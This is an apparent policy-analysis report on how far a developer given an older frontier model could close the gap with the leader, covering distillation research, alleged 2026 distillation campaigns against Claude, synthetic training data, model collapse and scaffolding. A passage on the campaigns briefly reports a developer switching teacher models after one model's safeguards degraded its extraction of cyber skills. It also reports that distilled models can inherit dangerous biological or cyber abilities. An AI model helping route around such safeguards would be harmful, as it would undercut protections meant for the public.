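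The low cost of distillation also makes it attractive to a recipient that prefers to keep building on its own model, perhaps because it designed that model for its own chips or does not trust a rival's weights. Distillation lets it transfer the shared model's skills into its own architecture. Its model will probably be slightly less capable than the shared one, as the models distilled from R1 were. But the recipient will fully understand its model's data and training, which should make later improvements easier.

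### Whether a stronger teacher is a better one

Experiments suggest that the teacher's age matters less for small students than one might expect if students cannot pass their teachers.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Dan Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for how good the student becomes. When a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training on the same compute until ordinary training catches up, at a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. When the developer has to train the teacher too and wants only one student, ordinary training is generally better.

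A recipient of a shared model has an advantage because someone else has already trained the teacher. But the advantage is largest for students that get little training for their size. To pass a frontier model, a recipient has to train a large student for a long time, and with enough training the teacher stops helping. The models tested were small and learning to predict text, so the training budget at which this would happen for a frontier model is unknown.

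Busbridge and colleagues also studied the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it. For a weak student, last year's model could therefore be as good a teacher as this year's, or better.

Etash Guha and colleagues found something similar for reasoning in *OpenThoughts* (2025), after running more than a thousand experiments on how to assemble training data. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, was the best teacher they tried, better than DeepSeek-R1 even though R1 scored higher on some of their target benchmarks. Their finished student, with 7 billion parameters, scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than the student of the same size that DeepSeek trained from R1. A student's performance evidently depends a good deal on which questions the developer asks the teacher and how many answers it collects to each.

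This is mildly bad news for a leader that delays sharing its models, because using an older teacher may set a recipient back less than the twelve-month delay suggests. The comparison is evidence that benchmark scores are a poor guide to teaching ability, but it is only weak evidence about teachers a year apart, since QwQ-32B and R1 came out within a few months of each other.

### Students that pass their teachers

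The most famous exception comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on the answers of a model of about GPT-2's level, including its mistakes. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. Adding a term to the loss that favored GPT-4's own confident answers brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

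GPT-4 had already acquired its ability in pretraining, and the weak teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to perform. Later theory fits this account. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved in 2024, for a simplified setting, that the student's improvement over its teacher is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher's answers after training, so a student that reproduces every answer has no guaranteed improvement.

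This exception can therefore help only a recipient whose pretrained model is better than the shared one. Suppose the recipient's model would match the leader's system of six months ago if its post-training were ideal. Its actual post-training is so poor that the finished system is worse than the twelve-month-old model it receives. If it trains its own model on the older model's answers and recovers half of the six-month gap, its effective lag falls to nine months. This example is generous, because Burns and colleagues measured test accuracy, not months, and because few developers are good at pretraining, the more expensive stage, but bad at post-training. Strong pretraining with weak post-training is more common for single skills. Lambert's example of a company with no training process for a particular skill fits this pattern well, and Claude Sonnet's temporary lead over Opus perhaps does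 too.

Students have sometimes outperformed teachers of the same size and design. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello et al., 2018) reported this, mostly for image classifiers. A student trained on a teacher's probabilities learns which wrong answers are nearly right, which can make it slightly more accurate than a teacher trained on the bare labels. But developers have usually distilled modern language models from larger or earlier ones already, so a recipient should not count on this gain. Checking or grading the teacher's answers before training on them is a more promising way to surpass the teacher, though it is no longer pure imitation.

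Combining several teachers is the exception an ordinary recipient can most easily use. Suppose three models each answer a type of question correctly 70 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, at least two of the three are right 78 percent of the time, so a student trained on the majority answer could beat all of its teachers. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time and the student gains nothing. Today's models learn from much the same web pages and often from each other's outputs, so their mistakes are probably closer to identical than independent.

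The larger benefit comes when the teachers are good at different things. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields and then distilled them all into one model, according to its December 2025 report on V3.2. The combined model performed slightly worse than the specialists in their own fields until further reinforcement learning closed the gap. A student trained this way covers more fields than any one of its teachers, but is not better than each teacher in that teacher's field.

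Developers already mix teacher models from different companies. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had another American company's best model solve security problems and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. An analysis of characteristic words and phrases, cited by Epoch AI, suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves. A recipient of an older model could combine it with open-weight models and its own models. The older model would then help only in subjects where it was still the best teacher available.

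### What the 2026 campaigns were worth

The largest attempts to learn from another company's models are the ones Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of making. In February, Anthropic published its first counts of exchanges, each of which is one request and Claude's reply. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter, obtained by Reuters, in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had yet seen. SCSP adds these two disclosures together and gets more than 44.8 million exchanges by four companies. In its September report, Anthropic gave much higher figures and named seven companies. All of these figures are minimums.

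| Developer | February and June disclosures | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

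Anthropic gives no count for the seventh company, SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. The table also covers only Claude. American security agencies said in their September advisory that Chinese developers had also been extracting capabilities from GPT, Gemini and Grok "since at least late 2024" (Associated Press, 2026).

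These are one company's allegations, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts it used. Even if the counts are right, many of the exchanges were not training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies. It says Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

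Lambert's estimate of the value dates from February and covers only Moonshot and MiniMax. In Interconnects he guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. His own team used 20 billion tokens for the fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3, and he thinks ten times as many would be quite reasonable. So the total was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He doesn't think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on the time lag.

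Lambert also judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that judgement is now out of date. According to the September figures, DeepSeek made more than five times that many exchanges every day for two weeks in July. If exchanges were as long as Lambert guessed, Alibaba's 151 million would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than any developer needs for fine-tuning. Either Alibaba's exchanges were much shorter or it used only a fraction of them. Past some point the number of tokens stops being informative, and R1's students needed only about 4 billion.

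Epoch AI tries to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On GPQA, models distilled from R1 matched ordinary Qwen models that had used several times as much pretraining compute. On MATH, they matched models that had used hundreds of times as much or more. Epoch AI distrusts these figures because they differ so much between the two tests, so it also looks at broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their teacher models, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do worse at recalling facts, however. Epoch AI bases its weak guess that distillation reduces compute several-fold on these cases.

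No student in these examples is better overall than its teacher. The saving is in reaching the teacher's level, so it affects the baseline lag but not the margin that remains after sharing.

Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can significantly improve coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and it attributes this to the transfer of general reasoning. That conflicts somewhat with Lambert's view that the benefits vary greatly by skill. But Anthropic published no scores with these findings, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains were or how close the distilled models came to Claude.

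Anthropic's June letter went further and argued that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The general public cannot use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy it, so the argument must be that learning from the weaker Opus models helps a company surpass Opus sooner. It may well do so, by saving the company the time it would have spent reaching Opus's level. To go beyond that level, the company would need its own methods, as would a recipient that starts with Opus's weights.

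In July China's commerce ministry denied that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang's article appeared. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the AI industry research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic also named three months after the article appeared. Tian calls distillation a widely used compression technique and says the allegations came from anxiety about American technological dominance.

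The most varied evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (November 2026). The documents show distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The people Reuters spoke to disagreed about how important distillation is, and neither side offered a measurement. An American official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

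Much of the activity Reuters describes has little to do with catching up. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, and companies want small models that keep selected skills. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of compute because one expensive query to an American model yields an answer they can reuse repeatedly. A recipient of older weights could expect the same benefits.

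### Current teachers and old ones

All the campaigns in Anthropic's reports used models that were current at the time. The September report names Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 as targets, and the oldest was only about half a year old at the time of the exchanges. Zhipu first tried to learn cyber skills from the newer Fable model and turned to Opus 4.6 only after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. The campaigns are therefore poor evidence of what the same companies would have gained from a Claude model from a year earlier.

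They would probably have gained less, because a model is less valuable as a teacher once other models match its skills. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Opus 4.6 was an unusually valuable teacher in February because no other model was quite as good at working through long tasks with tools. He expected that advantage to fade within a few months, as it already had in mathematics, where a developer can choose among many good teachers. After a year, a recipient may be able to learn almost all of a model's skills elsewhere.

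Researchers did use old teachers in two of the papers in the Reuters review. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4, by then two years old, along with the newer GPT-4o, to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, then 21 months old, to write plans for AI agents working together on programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work. Both teams could have chosen newer teachers, so they evidently found the old ones good enough. But they wanted small models for particular jobs, which an old model can teach well.

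## Can an older model make training data for a better one?

A new model trained to imitate an older one learns its mistakes along with its skills. A developer can avoid this by using the older model only to produce material and using something else to decide what is worth training on. For example, the older model can write programs, and a computer can run them to find out which ones work. The results add information the older model did not have, so a new model trained on the working programs learns from better examples than the older model ordinarily produces.

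In Interconnects, Lambert calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models from day to day. Developers use models to rewrite web pages for pretraining, solve problems whose answers a program can check, grade other models' answers, and write practice problems for reinforcement learning. A recipient could use a year-old frontier model for any of these jobs. But the recipient could also use an open-weight model, so sharing the older model could reduce the leader's margin only if that model makes better data than the open ones.

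### Solutions that pass a test

Suppose the older model solves a certain programming problem 10 percent of the time. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

and on average two succeed. The developer runs all 20 programs, discards the failures and trains on the rest. The model's usual answer to this problem is wrong, but every answer in the training data is right. A student that learns to write such programs at the first attempt has passed the model that wrote them, at least on problems of this kind.

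The method stops working when successes are too rare. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 20 attempts have only an 18 percent chance of producing a solution, and raising that chance to 88 percent takes about 210 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, it takes about 21,000. If the model never solves the problem, extra attempts don't help.

This approach also needs a reliable checker, especially for hard problems. Suppose the tests pass every correct program but also 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model writes a correct program 10 percent of the time, about 31 percent of the programs that pass are wrong. If it writes one only 1 percent of the time, about 83 percent are wrong. Business plans and research proposals usually can't be tested this way at all.

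The same arithmetic gives a rough value for a stronger generator (the model that writes the data). An open-weight model that solves the problem 2 percent of the time needs about 104 attempts to do as well as the older frontier model does in 20. A recipient can therefore make up for a weaker generator with about five times as many attempts, which may cost no more if the weaker model is much smaller. The best reason to want the older frontier model is that it sometimes solves problems the open-weight model never will, however many attempts it gets.

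*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of checking in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI published all the training data for its Olmo 3 models. For each of a set of Python problems, the team collected up to 16 solutions from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. Tests can show that a program is correct, but they don't measure how much a student model will learn from it, and the checked solutions were not clearly better training data. In a trial with 100,000 examples, the team used them in place of its usual code examples, and one coding score rose from 34.7 to 37.8 while another fell from 35.4 to 30.5.

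A second dataset consisted of problems paired with programs that check the answers. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote solutions, and the team kept the correct ones. Adding about 250 million tokens of this material to a 5-billion-token training run raised scores on mathematics and coding tests by one or two points.

The team put much of its synthetic data into midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. About 58 of the 100 billion tokens in this stage were synthetic. In a test on an earlier version of the mixture, adding worked reasoning and instructions raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and scores did not fall on any group of tests. This result fits the view in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that reasoning data from strong models helps most when a developer introduces it early. But a mixture weighted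 towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 3.5 points higher on mathematics than the final one and almost 8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science and engineering.

Olmo 3 is also a partial test of whether older models can generate useful training data, since most of the models that supplied its data had been out for at least seven months when it was released. After fine-tuning on synthetic examples, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 percent on the 2024 AIME. Further post-training, including long reinforcement learning, raised this to 80.6 percent in the later 3.1 version. DeepSeek-R1, which generated some of the fine-tuning examples, scored 79.8 percent, though the test settings may have differed. On graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3.1 scored 57.5 percent, about 14 points below R1. Olmo may have caught up in mathematics and not in science because mathematical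 answers are easy to check. R1's size may also explain the science gap, since it has about twenty times as many parameters and larger models can store more facts.

### Grades and practice problems

Where no program can check an answer, a developer can have a model grade it, as DeepSeek did with Claude. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so an older model could in principle help train a student better than itself, though it would be much less reliable than a set of tests. If the grader approves every right answer and 30 percent of wrong ones, and the student is right 10 percent of the time, nearly three quarters of the approved answers will be wrong.

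In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert doubts that Chinese developers gain much by using the strongest models to grade a student model's attempts. He says that graders are "messy" in reinforcement learning, and that developers could not afford to use a model like Claude Fable as one. A recipient that holds the weights pays no fee for each grade, but it still has to run a large model on every attempt.

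Models are more convincing as graders when the question is narrow. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes RePro, a method that trains a 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages. The training rewards the model for the quality of its text and for faithfulness to the original. According to the paper, RePro outperforms ReWire, which uses a 70-billion-parameter generator. A recipient does not need a frontier model to judge whether a rewritten page has kept its meaning.

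Writing practice problems may be a better use of an old model. According to Lambert, getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of assembling fine-tuning data, especially prompts that come with an environment, a simulated setting where a model can act and software can score the result. The old model doesn't need to be able to solve the problems it writes, as long as the developer has another way to get the answers. For instance, the old model could insert a bug into a working program, and the program's existing tests would show whether the model being trained had fixed it.

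In *It's All Training* (2026), the developer PleIAs changed the numbers in about 3,000 mathematics problems and recomputed each solution with software. Ettinger and colleagues had a model write 100 variations on each of 7,500 problems from the training set of the MATH benchmark, then write solutions as Python programs and as conversations. Training on an equal mix of this material and web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The score on a separate set of school-level problems rose by 13.9 points, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from the variations' resemblance to the MATH test.

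A recipient trying to surpass the shared model also needs problems that are hard enough, because a student learns little from reinforcement learning if it already solves every problem it gets. An older model can write harder problems by combining several steps or adding constraints, but the mathematics dataset in Olmo 3 is not a test of this, because it was meant to produce *similar* problems.

### Rewriting text for pretraining

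A generator needs the least knowledge when it rewrites existing text. A web page supplies the facts, and the generator turns them into, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The student model gets the same facts with less clutter and in a form closer to how people will use it.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when this helps. With large amounts of training data, models learned to predict text to a given accuracy 5 to 10 times faster from a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text than from web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone.

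Researchers had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, then trained about 200 small models on the rewrites. The 8-billion-parameter model's rewrites were consistently better training data than the 3-billion-parameter model's. The 70-billion-parameter model's questions and answers were about as useful as the 8-billion-parameter model's, and its polished prose was consistently worse.

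*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Each student had 1 billion parameters and trained on equal amounts of web text and rewritten text. Students averaged 47.3 percent over 14 tests when the generator had 1 billion parameters, 48.8 percent when it had 3 billion and 49.2 percent when it had 8 billion. A student trained on the web text twice, with no rewritten text, scored 45.5 percent. Among four generators from different developers, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score but produced the best data. The team works for DatologyAI, which sells data curation and benefits if a good recipe matters more than a big generator. But Kang's co-authors, most of whom worked at Meta, found much the same thing.

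In the most thorough comparison, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens with models of 135 million to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the average scores across 12 benchmarks for student models of four sizes trained on web pages that Google's Gemma 3 models had rewritten as mathematics problems.

| Student's parameters | 270M generator | 1B generator | 4B generator | 12B generator | 27B generator |
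|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

The smallest generator is clearly too weak, but above 1 billion parameters, scores don't improve steadily with generator size. Repeating a run with different random settings moved scores by up to about half a point, so many of the remaining differences may be due to chance.

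The prompt mattered more than the generator. A 1.2-billion-parameter student scored 15.3 when trained on mathematics problems written by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.0 when trained on plain summaries by the same model. The best ordinary web text gave 13.8. The main exception to the levelling-off was a complicated prompt that asks the generator to reason about a page and plan before rewriting it. With that prompt, data from the 4-billion-parameter model gave a score of 14.6, compared with 13.7 for data from the 1-billion-parameter model. A frontier model might do better still on tasks that need this much reasoning.

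One reason a more capable generator can produce worse data is that its outputs are more repetitive. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, while SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, gave complete solutions in only 68 percent of its outputs. Student models still learned more from SmolLM2's data. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with the same word, whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

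For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen 3 to regenerate datasets that other researchers had made with Llama models, because the originals had restrictive licences. The new mathematics datasets were about as good as the originals or slightly better. One raised the MATH score by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, though it also contained more text. The new code dataset was weaker, raising a coding score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

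None of these studies tested a frontier model for rewriting text in bulk. The largest generator in the three size comparisons was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is far weaker than last year's best models. But a recipient is unlikely to use a frontier model that way because of the compute required. According to Niklaus and colleagues' figures, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, while ReWire's 70-billion-parameter model took about 352,000 GPU-hours to write 400 billion.

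A more practical plan is to have the strong model write a small number of examples and use them to train a smaller, cheaper model to generate the rest. *It's All Training* used a frontier model to write the examples, and smaller models trained on them turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few other documents into almost 80 billion tokens. An older frontier model or a good open-weight model could write such examples. The strongest model may not be the best teacher anyway. Lambert says that the Olmo and OpenThoughts teams have both struggled to bring stronger teachers into their recipes, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model".

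Rewriting text helps a recipient catch up by less than the largest reported speedup suggests, because that speedup is measured against ordinary web text, which frontier developers do not train on. *BeyondWeb* reports that its data trained an 8-billion-parameter model 7.7 times faster than ordinary web text did. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would be worth more than ten months, nearly the whole of a twelve-month delay. But Maini and colleagues list GPT-5, Grok and Kimi K2 among the models whose developers report using rewritten text or gaining from it. Against an earlier synthetic dataset, the speedup was 2.7 times, or about five months, and even that helps a recipient catch up only if the leader's data is no better than that dataset. Even a developer that has received nothing from the leader can make such data with a small generator.

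The gain may also be smaller for a frontier-sized student. Kang and colleagues predict that larger students benefit less from a high proportion of synthetic text, but they extrapolated a long way, from models with 3 billion parameters to models with 400 billion.

### Model collapse

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued that training on model-written text would eventually ruin models, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a language model on real text, a second model on the first one's output, and so on. The later models first lost rare material, then ended up producing nonsense.

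When each model trains on its predecessor's output, rare facts can disappear by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's training documents mentions a certain disease, and the model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, mentioning the disease at the same rate. The probability that none of them mentions it is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. In that case, the successor never learns of the disease and cannot include it in the documents it writes for the next model. Small errors also accumulate, because each model is trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts.

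The usual reply is that developers keep the original documents in the mixture, so the disease reappears in every generation's training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues were more pessimistic. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob's group found that even 1 percent of synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories.

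Kang and colleagues' results support the reply for rewritten text. They found no sign of degradation at the scales they studied, and estimated that almost every mixture containing synthetic data would ultimately beat web text alone. But training only on textbooks that a model wrote from little more than a topic gave notably worse results than training on web text. A mixture with two thirds textbooks also fell short, much as the collapse papers predict. A recipient that relied on an older model to write training text from scratch would probably be disappointed.

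More recent experiments also favour mixing. In all four formats that Niklaus and colleagues designed, an even mix of synthetic and web text beat synthetic text alone. For tutorials, the mix scored 14.3 and synthetic text alone scored 12.3, but for mathematics problems the difference was negligible. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each web page up to 32 times, which produced about 18 times as much rewritten text as real text. A small student trained on a mixture of the two got better at predicting real web text as the number of rewrites grew, until the gains levelled off. At 32 rewrites, the student did as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real text, and inserting explanations between passages instead raised this to 1.80 times. These are savings in text, not compute, because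 the researchers assume that the developer can train for as long as it likes. Commercial developers already mix on a large scale. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes combining more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion web tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models.

*It's All Training* goes further and drops the web text, relying on the Wikipedia articles to keep the generated text factual and varied. Its 600-million-parameter model beat models of the same size trained on web documents or Wikipedia by 11 to 17 points. Niklaus and colleagues, however, scored an earlier release of the dataset at 10.0, well below the best web text at 13.8. They trained for much less time and used different tests, so both results may be right, but they leave some doubt about training without real text.

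Filtering reduces errors but can make the data narrower. If a developer has the model attempt each problem 20 times and keeps only the solutions that pass a test, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries has only about a 2 percent chance of being included. The training data then consists mostly of problems that the model already finds fairly easy, which are the least useful for training a better one. The developer can counter this by keeping fewer solutions to each easy problem and having the model make more attempts at the hard ones.

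Kang and colleagues studied a single round of training on synthetic text and leave open what happens over several rounds. That gap matters less under delayed sharing than for a developer working alone. The recipient gets a new model at every handover and can use it to make the next batch of data, so it never has to build a long chain of models trained on one another's output.

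## How much can further training and scaffolding add to the older model?

A recipient that holds the weights can apply its data, its compute and any newer methods directly to the shared model instead of training a second one. Several American companies now do this with Chinese open-weight models, and on some coding tests their versions come close to the best models available. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement a recipient would get if it started with the leader's model, which the leader's engineers have already worked hard to improve.

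### Five ways to improve a finished model

Fine-tuning on worked examples is usually the cheapest way to train the older model further. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards costs more because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a programming problem, two of them pass the tests, and each pass earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the software reinforces the two successes with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and discourages the six failures with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The recipient therefore needs problems that the model solves only sometimes, and harder ones as the model improves.

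Continued pretraining extends a model's original training with new text. A year-old model lacks information about the past year's software, events and research, which new text can supply. The cost depends on how much text the developer uses. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). To make Kimi K2.5, it trained the pretrained version of K2 on about 15 trillion more, nearly doubling the total, according to SemiAnalysis. More text does not teach a model to carry out long tasks, according to Microsoft AI (2026). The company used reinforcement learning to teach its model MAI-Thinking-1 to reason.

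Longer reasoning and scaffolding instead make each use more expensive. Having a model answer a question 64 times and submit the most common answer is affordable for a few important problems but very expensive for millions of users.

### The 2023 estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to put such techniques on one scale, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a technique let a smaller model beat a larger one. They took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's as the technique's compute-equivalent gain. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, trained as a checker, picked the best. The pair beat a 175-billion-parameter model that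 had only ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
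| An agent scaffold that searches over many attempts | over 10 on a coding test | none | 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions | over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

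Most of the techniques surveyed improved a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and for many the equivalent increase was more than twentyfold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 8 months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 16, so a single cheap technique would seem to erase most or all of a twelve-month delay.

Further training and scaffolding would not add as much to today's frontier models as they did to the models in the comparisons, mainly because those models started without the technique being tested. Today's frontier models already reason step by step, use tools and follow instructions. Many of the gains are also confined to one type of task.

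The gains also don't multiply when techniques are combined. DeepMind made six changes, one after another, to its programming model AlphaCode, and the share of problems solved went from 6.7 percent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2. Three of the changes lowered the score slightly when added to the others, and all six together were worth about six times the training compute. Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science, shows a similar overlap. On school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on cleaned papers was worth about 5 times the training compute, and adding a majority vote over many answers raised this only to about 6 times. On harder competition problems, the same calculation gives 1,700 times for fine-tuning and 1.2 million times with voting, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open how large the combined gain is and how the gains change with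 model size.

A few of the cases start from a strong baseline, which makes them more useful here. Training the checker to judge every step of a solution, not only the final answer, produced a gain of about 8 over an already good checker. At tenfold yearly growth, that equals almost eleven months, but it was measured on one mathematics test and required people to label 800,000 steps of reasoning.

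### New scaffolds for existing models

A better scaffold can put an older model ahead of its successor. Davidson and colleagues cite a scaffold called LATS, which lets a model explore several versions of a program, run them and learn from the failures. With it, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 prompted with only a few examples on a coding test. But the developers of LATS also tried it with GPT-4, which then outperformed GPT-3.5 again. The leader can use any published scaffold too, so a new scaffold shortens the lag only if it helps the older model more.

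Recent evidence on whether better scaffolding helps weaker models catch up is mixed. Harvey, an American company that makes AI for law firms, tested several models on corporate legal work in its own scaffold and compared their scores with those from the test maker's scaffold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 67.5 percent in Harvey's scaffold, up from 58.8 percent. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, gained 7.7 points, so the gap between the two narrowed by only one point. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.2 points.

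Models often do best in the scaffold their own developer uses. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, lists scores from Cursor's scaffold beside those the models' developers published. On a test of work in a computer terminal, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 in Cursor's scaffold, while OpenAI reported 77.3. That gap is about twice GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.2 in Cursor's scaffold. A recipient that gets weights without the leader's scaffold may therefore spend its first months recovering performance the leader already had.

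The best argument that scaffolding favours weaker models comes from an August 2026 experiment in which six models built the same task-management program from a description of its design (Canedo, 2026, *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*). The description came in five formats with the same content, from ordinary prose to exact definitions in a programming language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 8.3 to 8.5 out of 10 in every format. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 5.6 with prose and 7.3 with its best format. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another small model, implemented a third of the required functions from prose and all of them from the exact definitions. When each model had its best format, the gap between the strongest and the weakest fell from 2.8 points to 1.7.

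These results are uncertain because Canedo ran only three trials for each combination of model and format, and Haiku's scores within a single format ranged from 5.5 to 8. Picking the best of five noisy averages exaggerates the benefit, especially for models with erratic scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst average in the experiment, 4.5, with the exact definitions that helped Gemini Flash. GPT-5 was also slightly more sensitive to format than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

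Even if the effect is real, someone has to write the specification. A recipient could do that for routine software, where an engineer knows what the design should be, but in research, working out the design is usually the hard part. Davidson and colleagues also describe an opposite effect, in which many techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, work well only in models that are already large.

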